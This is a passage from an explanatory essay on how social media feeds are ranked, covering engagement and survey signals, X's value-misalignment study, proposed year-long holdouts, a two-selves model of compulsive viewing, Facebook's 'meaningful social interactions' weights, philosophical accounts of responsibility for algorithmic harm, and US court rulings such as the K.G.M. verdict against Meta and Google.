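All of these methods still infer what people want from what they do. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), that a click is ambiguous because the platform doesn't know what the person experienced afterwards. Companies therefore ask some users whether a video was informative, or whether they want more posts like the one they just saw. They train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. This uses the same technology as predicting clicks,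 and the ranking formula can likewise give the predicted answer a weight.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of researchers and former platform staff, cites studies in which combining survey answers with engagement raised users' reported satisfaction. But a question about a single post captures an effect nearly as short-term as a click does. Someone could approve of each of 50 videos and still regret spending the evening on them. Asking about the whole month would capture the regret, but the company would again face the credit assignment problem of working out which videos caused it.

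Explicit controls, such as settings for blocked topics, let people state their preferences more directly, but Stray said that only 1% or 2% of people use them. Facebook and Instagram also put a small cross on each post, which gets much more use. Stray said that pressing it is strongly correlated with what people say about a post when asked. But the Knight-Georgetown group found that controls often appear to have little or no effect on the feed.

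A platform could also ask people about their general values and rank posts to match. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far X is from doing this. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a browser extension to collect each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and the feed of accounts they follow. They scored both the users and the posts on 19 values, from humility to hedonism (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

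Posts from the accounts people followed on X reflected their stated values, but the posts its algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Epstein and colleagues trace this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values but often replied to things that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn much more from them than from likes. The researchers add in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

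Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the model's reply predictions had indeed been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X had since boosted those predictions 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's published code only quadruples the weight. Bier gave no data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The fix changed how much a reply counts depending on who wrote the post, without using a longer horizon or a survey.

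The study gives good evidence of a mismatch and a plausible account of its cause, but it was observational, and the researchers did not change the weight on replies to test that account. It also doesn't show that people would be happier with a feed that matched their answers, since someone who cares about protecting nature may want to know what its opponents are arguing. The researchers have built an extension that re-ranks feeds by stated values, and they acknowledge that it could produce echo chambers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the opposite possibility, that people would still prefer divisive or hostile posts after thinking about it.

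### Year-long holdouts

The Knight-Georgetown group wants companies to optimise for "long-term value to users", meaning what people want when they think ahead rather than what they do on impulse. Companies could measure this through stated preferences, surveys or other deliberate signals. The group proposes that every platform offer at least one feed built for long-term value and make it the default for minors. A company that doesn't know what benefits minors in the long term would have to give them a feed without personalisation. Companies would also publish how they measure long-term value, which signals they weight most heavily, and which metrics they use to judge their product teams.

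To check the results, each platform would start a new holdout every year, freezing the product for a representative group of users for at least 12 months while everyone else received the year's changes. The holdout group would receive only changes that prevent immediate harm, such as those that reduce suicidal thoughts. The platform would then compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, what they said in surveys, and how they scored on measures of harm. It would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them.

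The auditor is there partly because a company could make its changes look good by neglecting the frozen holdout group. If engineers stopped retraining that group's models, the group's feed would get worse, and the main product would seem to have improved.

A holdout of this kind can detect fairly small differences in retention. If about 80% of people stay for a year, a holdout of 12,600 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference between it and a much larger main group. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference, the holdout would need about 1.3 million people.

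The harder problem is that the comparison combines a whole year of changes. If 99 of them each raised retention by 0.1% and one lowered it by 5%, the company could publish a gain of almost 5% and never learn about the harmful one. The comparison also starts from last year's product. If that version was already making people lose sleep, both groups could keep losing it at the same rate, and the comparison would not show it. The proposal is therefore better at detecting that a product is getting worse than at judging whether it is good for people. Its authors include Stray and Leif Sigerson, so its support for long experiments is not independent of the industry papers that recommend them.

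### One user with two selves

A longer horizon can fail even if a company measures every visit perfectly and nobody's tastes change, because people may consume things they would rather not be offered. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

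Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive self continues automatically if the item was tempting enough. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The probability that an item is tempting enough is p, which they call the content's "moreishness".

An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. A session therefore has a wanted part, with an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, with an average of p/(1 − p). The expected length T and the expected value S to the reflective self are

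T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items per session, each worth 2 more than the alternative. Suppose the platform then raises only p.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
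| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, viewing nearly triples while the user's own valuation falls by 90%. Just above p = 0.909, the user quits without warning, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". This would puzzle a company that had seen engagement rise at every step.

Extending the horizon doesn't solve the problem. If the user can have at most one session a day, they come back every day of the year whether p is 0 or 0.9. Retention is therefore the same, but total viewing rises from 1,825 items to 5,110. A system that maximised viewing over one year, or over ten, would choose a p just below the point at which the user leaves, where the app is worth almost nothing to them.

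Tempting content can still be good for users. Suppose that items are better the more moreish they are, so that v = 3 + p. The user's valuation then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that. Engagement rises throughout, so session lengths alone don't show when the valuation starts to fall.

### When returning is evidence of value

Stray partly defends retention as a goal. Someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and people spend more time on things that matter to them. The two-selves model partly supports this, since a daily visit shows that S is above zero, but not by how much.

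Retention is more informative when users have different alternatives. In the example, a user stays until the number of unwanted items per session exceeds 5 × (v − W)/W, where W is the value of the user's time elsewhere. The limit is 2.5 items for someone whose time is worth 2, 10 for someone whose time is worth 1, and 25 for someone whose time is worth 0.5. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of all three and raises the number of unwanted items from zero to four. The third of users with the best alternatives leave, but average viewing across the original users still rises from 5 items to 6 because those who remain now watch 9. A company that tracked only total viewing would see this as a success and miss the loss of users. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both total viewing and the number of users.

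The same calculation shows why a lack of alternatives weakens the defence. The people with the least to do elsewhere put up with ten times as many unwanted items as those with the most, so their loyalty is poor evidence that the feed serves them well. Being unable to leave without losing touch with friends has a stronger effect. If the middle user would lose the equivalent of 5 units per session by quitting, they would keep coming back until S fell to −5, watching 20 items when they wanted 5.

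Habit also weakens return visits as evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self decides when to open the app, and it leaves out habit formation. The *Digital Addiction* experiment found that people can foresee their habits and still hardly act on that foresight. If a user opens the app by reflex or because of a notification, the return visit no longer shows even that S is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar effect when friends share videos through other services, because the reflective self has no chance to refuse.

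A company can try to measure the unwanted part of a session. It could ask people how much they had meant to watch and compare that with what they watched, which in the example would be five items against 14. It could also insert a suggested break. People who still want to watch will carry on, while those who were continuing on impulse may leave. If the gap is large or many people leave at the break, the company would have a warning that its content is too moreish, without waiting a year. But Kleinberg and colleagues caution against just minimising unwanted use, because an app that nobody opens also has no unwanted use. In the version of the example where tempting items are also better, eliminating unwanted use would reduce the user's own valuation from 11.5 to 10.

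## Dividing responsibility between the algorithm and the people behind it

A company's feed can become as tempting as users will tolerate even if nobody at the company decided to make it so. Staff launch the versions that do best in tests, and a model learns which posts keep people watching. If the feed harms people, the staff can blame the algorithm. Whether this excuses them depends partly on what "responsible" means.

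Causal responsibility means having helped bring something about, as a storm can help cause a shipwreck. Moral responsibility means that others can fairly blame someone or demand an explanation, which normally requires that the person had some knowledge and control. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as a captain's duty to keep passengers safe, and it exists before anything goes wrong. A ranking model can be causally responsible for harm, but resenting it is pointless. A manager can have a duty to prevent harm that somebody else causes. Statutes and courts decide legal liability separately.

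Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is an unusually good case for examining these differences because internal documents describe how staff designed the change and what they learned afterwards. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later gave these documents to Congress.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The company gave its News Feed teams a new official metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour contact between friends and family, which research suggested was better for people than passively watching videos. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make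 Its Platform a Healthier Place* that staff also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The main weights for the first half of 2018 were:

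| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook's formula counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. It halved the points if the two people belonged to the same group, and multiplied them by 0.3 if they were strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave a reaction five times the value of a like to signal that the post had made a greater emotional impression.

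By the company's own measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But warnings had already begun to arrive:

- In the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom thought their feeds had got worse.
- That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".
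- In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to 13 other publishers and sites.
- In April 2019, two researchers passed on complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.
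- In the same month, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshared posts among people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author.

In spring 2020, Facebook removed "downstream MSI" from the formula for posts about health and civic matters. Downstream MSI raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that reducing its role helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

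The documents are strong evidence that Facebook was warned, but weaker evidence that the change made politics nastier. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Experiments on real feeds have also found little or no effect on polarisation. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed. This is a good answer to the claim that the change caused those divisions, but not to the claim that it filled people's feeds with angrier posts.

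### The excuse in four steps

Written out as an argument, "the algorithm did it" looks like this:

1. The learned ranking produced the harm.
2. Nobody chose or foresaw that ranking.
3. People answer only for what they chose or could foresee.
4. Therefore, nobody answers for the harm.

The premises have problems, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from them. Someone can foresee a harm without foreseeing the ranking that leads to it. For example, a company that rewards arguments can expect more arguments without knowing which posts will start them.

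### What the model learned and what people chose

On Facebook, as on X, changing a weight could reverse the order of two posts while every prediction stayed the same. Suppose the system has to rank a family photo and a political provocation, with these invented probabilities:

| | Family photo | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a significant comment | 0.01 | 0.03 |
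| Score with 30 points for a comment | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Score with 5 points for a comment | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Even if all four probabilities were exactly right, the provocation would still rank higher under Facebook's weights. It would rank lower if a comment earned fewer than 7.5 points. The ranking therefore depended both on what the model learned about how people behave and on how much employees chose to make each kind of behaviour count.

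If the provocation came from someone the user didn't know, the lower multiplier for strangers would put the photo back on top, since 0.95 × 0.3 is 0.285. The multiplier would probably not help if a friend had reshared the provocation, because a comment would then count as contact between friends.

The weights also did not follow automatically from the research. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a significant reshare earned as many points as a significant comment. Jenna Burrell of the non-profit Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the internal note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. One divisive BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. Under the published definition, critical comments counted as "significant" if they were long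 enough, just as favourable ones did.

### Why causal shares do not settle blame

If both the model and the weights contributed to a harm, it can be hard to divide the blame by how much each contributed, because the shares may add up to more than the total harm. Suppose a harm of 10 units happens only when the predictor overestimates how many people will comment on angry posts and comments also have a high weight. Correcting the predictor would prevent all 10 units, and so would lowering the weight. If a cause's share is the harm that removing it would prevent, each cause's share is 10 units, and the shares add up to 20.

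An equal split makes the shares add up to the total harm of 10. If the two causes are added one at a time, the harm occurs only when the second is added, so the second is assigned all 10. Each cause comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average of 5, which economists call its Shapley value. But the shares depend on how the causes are counted. If two managers must both approve the high weight, there are three necessary causes and each gets 3.3, so the predictor's share falls by a third even though its builders did nothing differently.

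The shares would also be the same whatever anybody knew, but the blame would not. If the model's builders knew about the skew and hid it from the people who set the weights, the builders are to blame. If the builders had no idea, and the people who set the weights had read a memo about angry posts but kept the weight high anyway, the blame belongs to the people who set the weights.

Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If both teams knew about the harm and did nothing, each could be fully to blame for all 10 units of it, just as two people who lock someone in a cellar together are each fully guilty of imprisoning that person.

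Causal analysis is still useful for choosing a repair. Retraining a predictor may be slow, whereas X made its changes to the "not interested" penalty just by editing a number in a file. But whoever can most easily make the repair is not necessarily at fault, since a platform may be able to easily stop a fraud that someone else committed.

### What staff could foresee

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) provides the best-known philosophical support for the claim that nobody foresaw the ranking. Matthias argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so the operator takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither of them could have predicted.

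Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if its average performance is excellent. The manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Because people are unwilling to give up such machines, society is left with harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that greater complexity makes it harder to explain afterwards what went wrong.

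Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer can predict the lift's performance statistically, but dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't occur.

Statistical predictions matter much more for a feed. Suppose each recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing somebody an abusive post. Nobody can tell who will see the next one, but a million independent recommendations will include about 1,000 abusive posts, with a 95% chance that the total is between about 940 and 1,060. Someone who sets a weight affects that total and can know roughly how much abuse to expect, even though they can't predict any single case.

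The lift also surprised its manufacturer. By April 2020, though, Facebook's position was closer to that of a manufacturer that had received reports of stranded passengers every few months for two years and kept the same settings. Few people would accept surprise as an excuse in that case.

Facebook's staff have a better excuse for launching MSI in January 2018. They had tested it three times on some users, but small tests like these miss how publishers and political parties adapt, and that adaptation later caused the most concern. Zuckerberg's stated aims were also benign. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest point out that harm can arise without bad intentions and even from efforts to prevent it.

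Facebook already knew that publishers would write for the formula, though. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), its public announcement of the change, the company promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But it may not have foreseen how well provoking anger would work.

According to Gizmodo, which reviewed the leaked documents, Facebook employees considered ranking too complex ever to get right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan also says that engineers have very little control over a recommender system's effects. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments.

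But Narayanan traces the lack of control partly to two principles that engineers follow. They try to treat all permitted content neutrally, and they trust the data over their own judgement about what people should see. A team that chooses to give up control in this way can fairly say that it did not predict a particular harm, but it also has more reason to watch for harm and move slowly. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst told Metz that a change like MSI amounted to "rewiring the whole network" and called for thousands of different tests.

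### Answering for what one failed to find out

The premise that people are responsible only for what they chose or could foresee is reasonable. It covers negligence, because a driver who never checks the mirror could have foreseen hitting a cyclist. But it offers an easy excuse if an organisation keeps its decision-makers ignorant. In Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021), a transcript of her Senate testimony, Haugen said that Facebook kept the teams responsible for growth apart from those that studied harm, and that new growth projects regularly undid the safety teams' work.

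If that is right, people on a growth team could honestly say they had not foreseen the damage. Their managers would still have a role responsibility to make sure somebody told them. What a person could foresee should therefore include what their job required them to find out. The company rejected Haugen's account of many issues and, the BBC reported, objected that she had told senators at least six times that she had not worked directly on the subject they were asking about. Her account of the separation between teams is one former employee's view, but Stepanov's memo independently shows a safety team asking for a change it could not make alone.

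The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a policy that it can be hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and known, and rejected the habit of blaming either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in the 1990s, and warned that people would also use the computer as a scapegoat.

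Blame can also fall on someone who had too little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include airline pilots and nuclear plant operators who took the blame when highly automated systems failed. The safety staff on Facebook's integrity team were in danger of becoming moral crumple zones, because they had a duty to limit harm from the ranking formula but needed permission to change it. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this.

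Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable for harm without being morally responsible for it. In their view, if a program interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct instruction and adapts, people can treat it as a source of harm and modify or remove it without settling whether it has a mind. This is sensible for repairs, because engineers can fix a harmful ranking before anyone has decided who is to blame. But a ranking model can't explain itself to the people it harmed, compensate them or decide to change. In April 2020, a person had to decide whether to modify the system.

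Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2023 that there is no responsibility gap. They argued that some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, and that any blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, depending on whether they allowed the machine to impose an unacceptable risk. On this view, there may be no one to blame for what happened with Matthias's lift. Facebook's staff, however, would have to show that the risk they took was acceptable when they launched MSI, and that it remained acceptable after the warnings.

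### The company as the optimiser

Blaming individuals may still fail to explain how the harm came about. A myopic model that predicts the next comment is not rewarded for making users angrier next year, and its predictions have no effect until somebody uses them to rank posts. The company does something more like long-run optimisation when it launches hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that raise its metrics.

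Suppose a company tests 200 small changes a year. Half raise comments by 0.1% and half lower them by 0.1%. Each change also raises or lowers the number of hostile posts people see by 0.1%, and 60% of the changes that raise comments also raise that number. If the company launches every change that raises comments, 60 of its 100 launches each year show people more hostile posts and 40 show them fewer. After a year, comments are up by about 10% and people see about 2% more hostile posts. After five years, they see about 10% more, although no employee wanted that and no launch raised the number by more than 0.1%, which is too small a change for most tests to detect.

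A company that selects for return visits could strengthen habits, much as population-based training selected models that made their own future easier to predict. Haugen described Facebook this way, as a flat organisation in which "the metrics make the decision".

Narayanan gives an example of a metric acting as a limit. Facebook trained a model to identify posts that users considered "bad for the world" and used it to rank them lower in the feed. The first successful version reduced objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so the company launched a weaker version.

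The comparison with an optimiser has limits, however, because selection can only favour effects that improve test results. When the Polish party wrote more attacks, people in both groups of any A/B test could see them, so the attacks gave neither version an advantage. Facebook's launch decisions favoured comments, and the party then responded to the new incentive.

Facebook also didn't pursue a single number. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg cited MSI as evidence that the company does not put profit first, because it made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. Nick Clegg, then its vice-president of global affairs, put the reduction at 50 million hours a day. But an internal note from November 2019 lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose with MSI in 2018. According to the same note, staff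 found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September 2018 they had put more video back into feeds in 11 countries. That change departed from MSI but still served daily use. Facebook's decision to restrict downstream MSI for health and civic posts is better evidence that the company sometimes gave weight to other aims.

The more serious objection is that "the company optimised for it" can become an excuse, just like "the algorithm did it", even though people choose the metric, the guardrails and the launch rule. Haugen herself said that letting metrics decide "itself is a decision", and that Zuckerberg, who held more than 55% of the voting shares, was responsible for it. Zuckerberg set one such launch rule, his condition for limiting downstream MSI, after a briefing on the harm.

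Calling the company an optimiser therefore helps explain how harm can build up without anyone intending it, but it doesn't remove the need to ask who set the rule. That may become harder to determine as software takes over more of the outer loop. Facebook's staff chose the 30 points for a comment by hand, whereas YouTube's agents can now write a reward and test it. The people who write the agents' instructions and approve the results would then be less directly involved in each choice, but they would still decide what counts as success.

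### What users contributed

Narayanan objects to blaming only human nature or only the algorithm. "People on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity" may both be partly true, because the design and people's behaviour together produce the outcome. A high weight on comments would not have favoured angry posts if people had commented only on posts they liked.

Clegg (2021) used a similar idea to defend Facebook in *You and the Algorithm*. In the full essay, republished by SmartCompany, he compared the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm ranks the resulting posts. But Clegg also wrote that "Facebook's decision makers" set the algorithms' parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody chose the ranking.

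Clegg's dinner analogy is a poor guide to responsibility because the shopper knows what the cook is likely to do with the ingredients. In 2018 a Facebook user could not know that an angry comment might earn a post 30 times as many points as a like. Clegg accepted that Facebook was less transparent to its users than the cook is to the shopper, and said that this should change. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects to his view that users freely make informed decisions. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers and business units usually set a recommender's goals and judge the results, while users take part mainly as subjects of A/B tests.

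Users as a group therefore contributed a lot to the outcome, but most individuals had little control and even less knowledge. If one person had decided not to comment on the BuzzFeed post, it would have had one fewer comment out of 16,000. This doesn't excuse someone who wrote a threat, because that person chose the words and could foresee their effect regardless of how the comment was ranked.

Publishers and parties knew more than ordinary users. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but that "you use what works". They felt trapped because a party that stayed positive would lose attention to its rivals. That pressure partly excuses them, but they still chose what to publish. Facebook's responsibility for the incentive doesn't make the parties less responsible for their attacks, just as the model's part in causing the harm doesn't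 make a manager who ignored a warning less to blame.

### Who could have changed what

We can apply Thompson's approach of examining each person's part to the main groups in the Facebook case. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report what individual model builders knew, so the entry for them describes what the job would normally involve.

| Group | What they controlled | What they knew | What they could have changed |
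|---|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Training data and predictions | How accurate the predictions were | Correct any skew, or report that angry posts scored highly |
| People who set the weights | Points and multipliers | The survey results at first, and later the warnings | Lower the points for comments and reshares |
| Experimenters | What the tests measured and for how long | Early gains in comments, then complaints about quality | Measure hostility, track publishers, advise against a launch |
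| Managers | Goals, staffing and launches | Whatever reached them, including the April 2020 briefing | Change the metric or accept a loss of MSI |
| Users | Their own posts, comments and settings | Almost nothing about the weights | Ignore or hide a provocation, or leave |

Model builders have the strongest excuse if their predictions were accurate, although a builder who noticed that angry posts were rising would have had a duty to tell someone. Experimenters could not have measured how political parties responded with an ordinary A/B test, but they could have looked for the response in other ways. By November 2018 at least one researcher had done so by analyzing comments and clicks, which required no new experiment. In the resulting memo, the researcher warned colleagues against choosing to "keep feeding users fast-food".

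The people who set the weights could have chosen differently, as their later changes show. Staff first cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a plan for October 2020, to zero. A document from that July mentions asking the communications team whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". This suggests they were thinking about the company's reputation as well as its users. It also shows people deliberately choosing a number that gets blamed on the algorithm.

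Zuckerberg had the most control and, by April 2020, knew about the problem. Haugen told senators that he may have refused the wider change because staff bonuses depended on MSI, but she described this as an interpretation she and Horwitz had reached. His motive matters less here than the fact that he had heard the proposal and could have approved it.

To judge whether he was wrong to refuse the wider change, we would need to know how much false or hostile content it would have removed and how much MSI would have fallen. Neither the Journal's reporters nor Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, give those figures. Clegg denied that Facebook wilfully ignored inconvenient research and argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. That general point is fair, and the leaked memos exist because Facebook did study its own harms. But defending the refusal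 as a trade-off means accepting that somebody weighed the options and chose one.

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company now thought the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

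## How courts and regulators have assigned liability

Unlike a moral argument about Facebook's feed, an American lawsuit usually has to resolve whether the feed is other people's speech or the company's own design before it can address what people knew and chose. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains that the law also protects a service's decisions about what to remove.

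If a girl sues a company because a video on its app taught her to starve herself, Section 230 normally blocks the claim, since someone else made the video. If she sues because the app woke her every night with notifications, her complaint is about something the company did, regardless of what the notifications said. A ranked feed is harder to classify because users wrote the posts, but the company ordered them using its own model and weights.

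### Two views of a recommendation

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Twitter, Facebook and Google without interpreting Section 230. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim argued that the companies had helped the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Court found that the relatives had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help with the attack. It described recommendation algorithms as infrastructure that matches any kind of content with the users most likely to want it. The companies knew in general that the group used their services, but the Court concluded that treating its posts like everyone else's did not make them accomplices.

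A federal appeals court treated recommendations differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had shown a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who unintentionally hanged herself. The court held that TikTok's choice of videos was its own expressive activity, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. The ruling let the girl's mother continue her lawsuit but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

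The reasoning in *Anderson* could also help platforms. If a ranking is TikTok's own speech, TikTok loses Section 230 protection but may gain First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment covers platforms that select posts by their own standards, but did not decide whether it covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Feeds ranked by predicted engagement are close to that second kind. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts Justice Amy Coney Barrett's view that algorithms may receive First Amendment protection with Justice Samuel Alito's doubts about moderation by AI.

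Plaintiffs have avoided much of this argument by suing over features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court allowed a claim about a Snapchat filter that recorded a user's speed, combined with rewards that encouraged dangerous behaviour. Snap had built both, so the claim did not depend on anything other users had posted.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A young woman known in court as K.G.M. brought the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. She said the design of several apps made her use them compulsively, which led to depression and body dysmorphia. The ABA Journal reports that Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports her testimony that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

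Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already ruled that a company is not liable for a "decision to allow certain content to appear on its platform", but may be liable for harm from a feature of the platform's design or operation (*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2025). She repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

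The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, dated 25 March, records the jury's findings that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm. The jurors also found that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that it failed to give an adequate warning. The question about knowledge covers dangers a company should have discovered as well as those its staff knew about.

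The verdict form covers Instagram as a single product. The answers don't show whether the jurors blamed notifications, infinite scroll, ranking or a combination, so the verdict does not establish that any particular feature is unlawful. It also assigns no liability to individual managers, although Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified.

Causation was the most disputed part of the case. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that the defence used medical records and testimony from K.G.M.'s mental health care providers to argue that social media had played only a limited role in their discussions with her, and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction. The jurors only had to find that Instagram was a substantial cause of her problems, not the main one. No experiment could show what would have happened to K.G.M.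 with a different app, so they had to weigh her history, expert testimony and the companies' documents.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta had to pay 70% and Google 30%. Meta's share is $4.2 million, about 0.002% of its $217 billion in stockholders' equity. The financial risk comes from the thousands of other people who are suing. Ten thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $42 billion.

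In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes her as also finding evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety. This finding about knowledge was stronger than the negligence questions required, and it supported the punitive damages.

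Both companies said they would appeal. Meta's spokesperson called the case an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. YouTube's spokesperson said YouTube was a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site.

### Whether design can be separated from content

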